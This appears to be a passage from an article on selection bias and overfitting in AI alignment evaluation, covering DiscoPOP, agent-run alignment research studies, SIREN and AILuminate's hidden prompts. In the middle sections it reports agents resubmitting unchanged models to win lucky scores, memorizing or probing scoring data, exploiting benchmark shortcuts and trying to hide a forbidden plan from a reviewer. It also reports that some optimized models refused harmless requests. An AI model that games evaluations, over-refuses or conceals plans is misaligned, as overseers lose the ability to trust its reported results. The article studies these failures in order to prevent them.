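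They named one of the seven DiscoPOP. If $z = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$ is the quantity inside the DPO loss, the DiscoPOP loss on a preference pair is

$$
\big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05
$$

The first term contains DPO's logistic loss, and the second contains an exponential loss. The weight moves toward the exponential loss as the model learns to favor the preferred response.

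The table compares the seven losses with two DPO models, one trained by the team and one already public. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against GPT-4, with standard errors of about 1 point for the raw rates and 0.6 to 0.7 points for most length-controlled rates.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| AQL | 7.95 | 11.1% | 13.6% |
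| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| AQFL | 7.93 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| CELL | 7.93 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| PFL | 7.90 | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| DPO, team's model | 7.89 | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| DPO, public model | 7.81 | 12.0% | 14.7% |

The winner on MT-Bench, DBAQL, beat the team's DPO model by 0.09 points out of 10. The two DPO models use the same loss but differ by almost as much, 0.08 points. On AlpacaEval 2, DBAQL scored below both DPO models. The seven losses averaged a length-controlled win rate of 13.3%, between the two DPO results, so the search's small gain on MT-Bench did not carry over on average. Luck with MT-Bench's 80 questions or real differences between the benchmarks could explain this.

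DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results on the other tasks, so those results also influenced the selection. DiscoPOP's length-controlled win rate is 2.0 points higher than that of the team's DPO model but almost the same as that of the public DPO model. In a Reddit summarization test, it scored slightly below DPO on three of four measures.

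The search may also have fitted DiscoPOP to one value of $\beta$. When Lu and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP struggled to converge with $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, or at 2.5 or above. They suggest this was probably because the search used only $\beta = 0.05$. New test prompts would not reveal this kind of overfitting unless researchers also changed $\beta$.

### Ten alignment failures

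Newer agents can design a whole training method, including its data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviors included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

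Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a method and described it in writing before training. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

The evaluator scored each submission on three to five public benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

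$$
\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}
$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, and it fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another. Its overall score was 26.4%, which implies it closed about 8% on the third.

A geometric mean makes it hard to win by doing well on only one benchmark, but it also magnifies the effect of luck on the weakest one. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, one standard error on 200 examples is about 7% of the gap. A lucky result of 15% instead of 8% on the third sycophancy benchmark would raise the overall score from 26% to 32%.

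The agents received the overall score and the result on each benchmark. They could also see one another's scores and code on a shared leaderboard and forum. Each submission therefore gave them much more information than a Ladder would have.

Adaptive overfitting requires only scores, so hiding a benchmark's test examples does not prevent it, although it makes training on those examples much harder. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark because it never sees the test examples. They do accept that selection inflates the winning result, and describe the agents' score as "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

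The same selection bias affects the comparison between the agents and people. The team asked for ideas from 28 safety researchers, who could not revise them after seeing scores. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Repeating the search shows that agents can reliably find a high-scoring method, but it does not remove the selection bias, because each run contributes its own best score.

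### Optimized, validation and final test benchmarks

The study assigned different jobs to three kinds of evaluation, which makes it possible to tell which results selection has inflated.

| Evaluation | What its scores decided | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized benchmarks | Which methods agents developed and which led the leaderboard | Inflates the winner's score |
| Hidden benchmark | Which leading method went on to further tests | None for the leaderboard's top method, some for the method chosen |
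| Petri audits | Nothing in the main experiments | None |

The hidden benchmark tested the same failure with different material, and the agents never saw its name or scores. For jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), the agents optimized scores on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the hidden benchmark was StrongREJECT. The next table gives the best optimized score for each failure and the new material in its hidden benchmark. The scores and method counts come from another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

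| Failure | Methods | Gap closed on optimized benchmarks | New material in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
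| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

The team first tested each leaderboard's top method on the hidden benchmark. That method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. If the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 studies. The hidden scores had played no part in choosing these methods, so the result is good evidence that some of each gain carried over to new material.

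For each failure, the team then compared the top three methods on the hidden benchmark and continued with the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set. The resulting bias is probably small. Choosing among three equally good methods on 200 examples would inflate the winner's score by at most about 3 points, according to the best-of-$K$ formula.

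The final test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior. A judge model rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

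In a later experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They tried more than 50 solutions and used Petri scores to choose among them, so Petri was no longer a held-out test. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agents used Petri scores to select solutions, a fresh set of audits might give a figure lower than 65%.

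### Leaderboard rank and audit results

Methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard did not always produce safer models. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Failure | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
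| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winning method improved the audit score by 6.6 points, and a method near the median improved it by 6.2. On deception, the winner did no better than the method near the median, and the lowest-ranked method made the model worse.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The benchmarks may be unable to produce further general improvement, the small target models may be close to their limits, or returns may continue more slowly. Adaptive overfitting would produce a similar pattern, since part of the top methods' lead would be luck that does not carry over to the audits. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations.

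### Searches that optimize one benchmark

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential for transfer. In one test, the team scored agents working on prompt injection only on the Open Prompt Injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other benchmarks in the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and did worse than no training on the other (−11.9%).

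A larger test on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 methods in total, with each team optimizing a different benchmark. The table gives the best result of the median agent in each team.

| Benchmark optimized | Gap closed on that benchmark |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The team then tested each winner on three refusal benchmarks that its agents had not optimized for. On a scale from 0 to 1, every winner's average score was within 0.03 of the untrained model's.

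These failures to transfer probably reflect distribution shift more than adaptive overfitting as this field defines it. The methods had learned to handle one style of test. The agents never saw the test examples, and luck with particular examples is unlikely to account for a gain of 70%, so a fresh sample from the same benchmark would probably show most of the gain. Testing on fresh prompts from the original source would therefore have made the methods seem more widely effective than they were.

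Optimizing a single benchmark also rewarded models for refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that the team rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods it accepted. Some rejected models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

### Lucky resubmissions and loose limits

Agents also exploited randomness in the scoring. Chen and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating in the records of 1,601 submissions and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

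If scoring noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten such submissions will score about 1.5 points too high on average, by the best-of-$K$ formula. Only one resubmission reached the top three of a leaderboard, and the team reported none of them as a winning method, so resubmission does not explain the study's large gains.

Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. People also cannot easily check such searches themselves, because the agents produce far more methods than anyone could rerun.

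Telling a coding agent that a held-out set exists may prevent crude cheating, such as memorizing the scoring data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two coding agents tried to improve the same score on Quran recitation data. One preferred general solutions even when they lowered its score, while the other memorized the rows used for scoring. When the instructions mentioned a held-out set, the memorization stopped and the large gap between the agents' scores disappeared. However, an agent that doesn't memorize can still overfit adaptively if it repeatedly receives scores on the held-out set.

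Selection can also weaken limits on side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The instruction-following check used only 200 test prompts, so it could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that check fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. No single drop was large enough to disqualify a method, but together the drops suggest a real loss.

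In separate week-long searches on two larger models, the winning submissions barely passed a limit on unnecessary refusals. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the winner's average refusal rating was 1.047, up from 1.011 before training, on a scale where 1 is best. It passed because the lower end of its confidence interval, 1.024, was exactly at the limit. The best submission that failed a check closed far more of the safety gap, scoring 48.0 against the winner's 21.6. When higher scores require more refusals, a search for the highest permitted score will tend to end at the limit, where chance can affect whether a method passes.

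### Transfer from chat to mathematics and code

In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how much of an automated search's gain transferred to other tasks. They gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

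The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The agents received a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}
$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct training labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work.

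The 0.97 result was tuned on the test set. Agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was essentially a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered some hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions prevented these tactics only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

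Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) then applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, where the task was to decide whether a solution was correct.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method kept nearly all of its advantage on mathematics and about half on coding, where it still recovered twice as much of the gap as the human baseline. The researchers could retune hyperparameters for the new tasks but could not change the methods. If they tuned on the new test scores, these results may also be slightly too high.

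Performance also depends on the new task, since luck on the chat data cannot explain why the same method scored 0.94 on one new task and 0.47 on the other. Wen and colleagues found that the second method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on coding. Correcting the original 0.97 for selection would therefore not be enough to predict how well a method will work on other tasks.

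A new test set can also share a weakness with the old one. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs to find out which were correct. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues report that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on harder or newer problems of the same kind. They recommend searching with several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones.

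The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, not 0.97. They suspect that the signal they extracted from the larger model's own preferences was too weak, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. Because the trial tested only one method, it cannot show whether the agents' other methods would work at that scale.

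## Safeguards for alignment evaluation

A team can keep its own tuning from inflating its reported score by choosing configurations on one set of prompts and testing only the chosen ones on another. This works equally well whether a person adjusts $\beta$ by hand or an agent trains a hundred models in two days. Unequal tuning, lucky seeds, a judge's biases and training on test items need other safeguards, some of which only a benchmark's maintainers can provide.

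### Separate prompts for choosing and testing

The validation prompts should come from the same source as the test prompts, and the same judge should score both. Otherwise the team may choose a configuration that suits different prompts or a different judge. After choosing a configuration, the team should run the test only once.

A validation set requires extra prompts and judge calls, which tempts teams to keep it small. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) split prompts from two public safety benchmarks, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, into 40 for validation and 200 for the final test. For a model that gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points on 40 prompts and 2.8 on 200. Forty prompts are enough to reject a bad configuration but not to choose reliably among good ones. A poor choice makes the final model worse but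 doesn't inflate the final score.

The same study trained a model on 800 harmful requests from the two benchmarks, after removing every validation and test prompt by its identifier. This prevents the model from memorizing the exact test prompts. However, a benchmark may contain several versions of one request, and a random split can put one version in the training data and another in the test set. Keeping all versions of a request in the same part of the split would avoid this.

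Readers cannot verify that a team ran its test only once. Separate validation prompts also do not remove any lucky gains that a method inherited from earlier methods tuned on the same test.

### Search budgets and expected performance

Equal tuning removes the advantage a new method gets from a longer search. However, it can multiply the compute needed for the baselines, and the comparison can still be unfair if the search range suits one method better. Disclosing the number of configurations requires no extra runs and lets readers estimate the likely excess with the best-of-$K$ formula.

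In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed a fuller disclosure: a curve that gives the best score a researcher can expect after trying $k$ random configurations. Suppose a team has tried $N$ configurations and sorted their validation scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. Then

$$
\text{expected best of } k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]
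$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $k$ scores drawn at random, with repeats allowed. For example, suppose five configurations of method A have win rates of 20%, 22%, 25%, 29% and 34%, and five of method B have 27%, 28%, 29%, 30% and 31%.

| Configurations tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 30.2% |
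| 5 | 32.0% | 30.6% |

The curve shows that B is the better choice for anyone who can do only one or two runs, but a results table with only the best scores would show A ahead by 3 points.

Every point on the curve beyond the first is an expected maximum, so luck with the prompts inflates it. The team should therefore use validation scores for the curve and still test the final choice on separate prompts. The formula also assumes random search. Mahadik and colleagues compared random search with four methods that use earlier results to decide what to try or continue. In simulations based on their Qwen3 results, they found that such methods can do better with a large enough budget. They released scores for all their checkpoints, so other researchers could draw these curves for DPO without training any models.

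### Paired errors, seeds and several comparisons

Pairing two methods' results by prompt makes their comparison more precise without extra evaluation runs. The team subtracts one method's verdict from the other's on each prompt and computes the standard error from those differences. For two models with 30% win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, pairing reduces the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.0.

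Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes the advantage of a lucky run but takes more training compute. The reported average should exclude the run that the search selected.

A paper that compares four new losses with DPO also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass. The third is above 0.025, so neither it nor the fourth is significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction would compare all four with 0.0125, and only the first would pass.

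None of these calculations repairs a test-tuned result.

### Preregistration of the judge and the main metric

Before the team sees any results, a preregistration for a preference optimization paper should fix the test prompts, the judge, the main metric, and the rules for handling unfinished answers and unreadable verdicts.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a model checkpoint together with its chat template, instructions, decoding settings, output parser and serving software. Changing any of these makes a new judge, so the model's name alone is not enough to identify the judge.

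Their own study shows how fixed rules can work. They selected 102 items from RewardBench 2 before calling any judge and set two requirements. A judge had to declare a tie between two identical answers, and it had to pick the better of two different answers often enough for the lower confidence limit to reach 75%. Two judges met the first requirement under both neutral and strict instructions. Under neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B also picked the better answer 82.4% of the time. Under strict instructions, this rate fell to 58.8%, with ties counted as misses, so the judge failed the second requirement.

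In an earlier part of the study, another judge picked the better answer 98% of the time under neutral instructions, but the team excluded it without a retry because its share of unreadable outputs exceeded the 1% limit. Without such a rule, a team could have changed the parser and kept the judge.

Preregistration takes little computation but reduces flexibility. A team may have to depart from its plan when something breaks, and should report it when it does. Preregistration also offers less protection on a public benchmark, because the team may already know which methods do well there. Unlike a multiverse analysis, preregistration covers only one plan.

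### Second judges and human raters

A second judge can reveal gains that depend on the first judge's preferences. Adding one requires no new training or responses, but the team must keep it out of tuning, because configurations tuned against both judges may come to exploit both. The second judge will miss any bias it shares with the first.

Human raters are a stronger check but expensive. If people compare two methods' responses on 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%, so it could confirm a large improvement but would probably miss a gain of 2 or 3 points.

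A judge's agreement with reference labels can also vary by task. In a further test on 485 items, Usami and colleagues found that one judge met both requirements overall. When given strict instructions, however, it picked the better answer on only 38% of items about following precise instructions. Human checks should therefore cover each main type of prompt.

The prompts affect how much judges disagree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) used different scorers to rate responses to prompts from several safety benchmarks. The average standard deviation between scorers was 0.107 on StrongREJECT, whose creators chose prompts with specific, verifiable answers, and 0.197 on HarmEval, whose creators chose prompts for toxic wording. For open-ended requests, maintainers could reduce disagreement by writing down what a good answer to each prompt must contain, but they would then be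 testing a narrower kind of quality.

### SIREN

A team that has narrowed its search to a shortlist may want to use one set of prompts both to choose from the shortlist and to estimate performance. SIREN, from the study of prompt tuning by Zhang and colleagues, is a method for doing this without scoring a choice on the items that determined it. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
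2. Score every candidate on evaluation items that the search never used.
3. Randomly split those items into a scoring part and a held-out part.
4. Give each candidate a weight based on its result on the scoring part.
5. Use the weights to average the candidates' results on the held-out part.
6. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
7. Estimate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the evaluation items 2,000 times.

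The weights in step 4 come from the softmax function. If candidate $k$ has score $s_k$ on the scoring part, its weight is

$$
q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_l/\tau}}
$$

A small $\tau$ gives almost all the weight to the best candidate, and a large one spreads the weight evenly. The reweighting in step 7, called a multiplier bootstrap, accounts for both ways an item can affect the result, through the held-out scores and through the weights. It doesn't require rerunning the search.

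In simulations with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the best score was 4.3 points too high on average, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval contained its target 94% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of reporting a result on the MMLU-Pro mathematics and law questions, using 176 combinations of subject, search program, model and search budget. The table gives each method's average absolute error in points and the number of cases in which it correctly identified whether tuning had improved on the default prompt. The "common target" is the value that SIREN aims to estimate.

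| Reported result | Error, common target | Correct direction | Error, own target | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on all items | 1.85 | 109 | 0.22 | 165 |
| Best candidate from one split, scored on the held-out part | 1.67 | 121 | 1.28 | 126 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 135 | 0.56 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 167 | 0.24 | 165 |

The first comparison favors SIREN because the other methods estimate the performance of a single chosen candidate. The second measures each method against its own target but treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a candidate scored well by luck on those questions, which is the main reason to distrust the best score.

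The main experiments used $\tau = 1$, which makes the weights nearly equal. If one of ten candidates scores 40% and the other nine score 30%, the best candidate gets only 11% of the weight, and SIREN's estimate is about 31%. That is right for a team that picks a candidate at random with those weights, but most teams would release the best one. In two tests that reran the whole search, the single prompt it returned did 0.35 and 0.8 points better than the weighted choice. A smaller $\tau$ would bring SIREN's target closer to the released model, but with no smoothing, the interval's coverage fell to 89.8% when candidates were nearly tied.

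The evaluation items must be separate from those used in tuning. If a team tunes on AlpacaEval 2 and then applies SIREN to the same 805 prompts, chance may already have inflated the score of every shortlisted candidate, and no way of splitting the prompts can remove that inflation. A team with a separate set could also choose one model in advance and test only that model on it, which gives an unbiased estimate with far fewer judge calls. SIREN is mainly useful when the team still has to choose among several candidates and cannot spare prompts for a further test.

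### AILuminate's hidden prompts

Maintainers can stop developers from tuning directly on test prompts by keeping the prompts secret. AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons, does this on a large scale. It measures how often a chatbot responds unacceptably to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts, drawn at random from one pool. Developers can use the practice set, but the official set is confidential. The group of language models that classifies the answers is also secret, so that developers cannot copy it to filter their own system's replies. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, developers can choose from four tests.

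| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Private | Yes |

AILuminate's online practice and official tests use the same evaluator on random samples from the same pool, so the difference between a developer's scores on the two would be a good estimate of how much tuning on the practice prompts inflates results. If 5% of a system's answers are unacceptable, the standard error of this difference is about 0.28 points, so AILuminate could detect a gap of 0.8 points in a single system.

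MLCommons describes the online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one but does not quantify the difference. Ghosh and colleagues leave all results out of their paper because those on the website may change. Publishing each system's scores on both tests, or the average gap across developers, would provide evidence missing from preference optimization research.

A gap between the practice and official scores could still understate overfitting. Prompt writers were allowed to write variations of a shared starting prompt, and a random split can put variations of one prompt in both sets. Tuning on the practice set would then raise the official score as well. Developers can also tune against the private evaluator through the online practice test, and any resulting exploitation would raise both scores equally.

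Ghosh and colleagues describe the public demo prompts as a tenth of the practice set, but the MLCommons page describes them as a random sample of the official test. If the page is right, 1,200 official prompts are public. Developers do train on the public prompts. For example, 533 of the 800 training requests in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* came from AILuminate.

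### Limited queries and coarse feedback

Even with hidden prompts, a benchmark still needs to limit how often developers can submit and how much detail they see in the results. AILuminate does not run official tests on demand, although a checklist in its paper marks "a very limited number of evaluations" per developer as not adopted. It reports results as five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires at most 0.1% unacceptable answers, and the other grades depend on comparison with a reference system.

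Like the Ladder's rounding, coarse grades reveal less than exact scores. If a developer sees only the overall grade and changes its system after each of ten official tests, there are $5^{10}$ possible grade histories, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.9 points for the next system's score at 95% confidence. If the developer also sees a grade for each of the 12 hazards, there are $5^{130}$ histories and the margin grows to 9.4 points. For a system fixed in advance, the margin would be 1.2 points.

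These are worst-case limits, and even the narrowest is far too wide to guarantee a rate of 0.1%. They do show how much the hazard grades weaken the protection. But a developer who sees only one grade cannot tell what to fix, so detailed feedback should come from the practice set.

### Refreshes and retirement

Replacing a benchmark's prompts removes score gains that came from luck on the old prompts or from memorizing them. Ghosh and colleagues held some prompts in reserve that can rotate into the official set, so that MLCommons can compare scores on new and old prompts. Reserve prompts from the original pool are better for this comparison than prompts written later, because they should be about as difficult as the old ones.

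*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) modernized the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and scored models on the English versions of both sets with the same judge and metric. This removes two common causes of a difference in scores. But the modernized prompts may also be harder, so a drop in scores could not be attributed to overfitting alone.

On the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both earned perfect scores because filters in their APIs blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. These scores are relevant to people who use those APIs, but they provide no information about the models' training or about which model is safer.

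Maintainers should retire a version of a benchmark when its prompts have leaked or when it no longer separates the leading systems. MLCommons requires developers who cite results from a retired version of AILuminate to label those results obsolete. Retirement makes it harder to compare systems over time, so maintainers should score some older models on both the old and new versions before the change.

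### Secrecy, judge costs and changing judges

Outsiders cannot check secret prompts for mistakes or bias. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, also warn of conflicts of interest when a company that runs a private benchmark sells services to the developers it ranks. They recommend keeping the test content private but publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The government department ISED Canada similarly advises evaluators, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

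The hardest question for a preference benchmark is whether to publish the judge's instructions. The null models of Zheng, Pang and colleagues won by imitating the layout of those instructions, which would have been harder had the layout been secret. But the wording can change verdicts, and outsiders could not study that effect if the instructions were secret. An independent auditor with access to the prompts and instructions could reduce this conflict but would need the trust of both sides.

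Truong and colleagues point out that testing a model through a company's interface sends every prompt to that company, which could record it. In August 2026, Google began a pilot designed to prevent this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment where Google could not see the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The evaluation used reserved MLCommons prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This protects the prompts from contamination, but a double-blind test still needs a limit on queries because a developer can learn from repeated scores.

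Hidden prompts also require the maintainers to run the judging themselves. If each of 2,000 prompts is judged in both answer orders, one submission takes 4,000 judgments and 100 submissions take 400,000. If the judge changes, the maintainers must rescore the stored responses of every model they still want to compare.

An open-weight judge avoids the risk that a company will withdraw it. Mahadik and colleagues used two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B. Maintainers would have to preserve the template, parser and serving software as well as the weights, since Usami and colleagues count those as part of the judge. But developers can query a public judge without limit, which makes it easier to exploit.

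### A protocol for comparing five losses

Suppose a team wants to compare DPO with IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO on one starting model. The following plan combines the safeguards that authors can use alone:

1. Collect 2,500 new prompts from one source, remove near-duplicates, and check that none appear in the training data. Randomly assign 500 to validation and 2,000 to the test.
2. Register the judge, its instructions, the baseline responses, the main metric and the rules for excluding prompts.
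3. Train 20 random configurations of each loss, with a search range that suits that loss.
4. Score all 100 models on the validation prompts and choose the best configuration of each loss.
5. Retrain each chosen configuration with five new seeds, which gives 25 models.
6. Score the 25 models on the test prompts once, and compare each new loss with DPO using paired errors and Holm's method.

Validation and testing each take 100,000 judgments when each pair of answers is judged in both orders. Using AlpacaEval 2 for both tuning and reporting would take about 80,000 judgments in total for the same 100 configurations, since each pair is judged only once.

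Using 500 prompts for validation is a compromise between choosing the best configuration and leaving enough prompts for the test. If the configurations' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chosen configuration's true win rate would be about 0.3 points below the best one's. Using 1,000 prompts would reduce this loss to 0.2 points. With 500 prompts, the winning validation score would be about 0.7 points too high on average, and the paper should report it beside the test score so that readers can see the drop.

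The precision of the final comparison depends on both prompts and seeds. With $n$ test prompts, $m$ seeds per loss, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, a cautious estimate of its standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}}
$$

A true difference must be about 3.3 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected at the strictest of Holm's four thresholds. The table gives this difference in points for $p = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 1$ point. The second column ignores variation between seeds, so it applies to a claim about two particular models.

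| Test prompts | Two particular models | Two losses, five seeds each | Two losses, ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 8,000 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The planned test could therefore detect a 3-point difference between two losses. The true threshold may be as low as 2.3 points, because averaging over five seeds should also cancel some of the error from the prompts. However, the team has to estimate the variation between seeds from a few runs, which raises the threshold slightly.

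A lead like SimPO's 8.3 points over DPO on the Mistral-7B base model would be easy to confirm, but one of 2.6 points could go undetected. Doubling the number of seeds would help about as much as doubling the number of prompts. If the team registered only one comparison, for a single new loss, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 3.0 points to 2.5.

Because the prompts are new, the test would also remove any chance advantage that the five losses gained from earlier work on public benchmarks. The test would not detect judge exploitation, so the team should add a second judge and have people compare the leading loss with DPO on several hundred test prompts. Once the team publishes the test prompts and their scores, later papers can use them for validation but will need new prompts for their own final tests.
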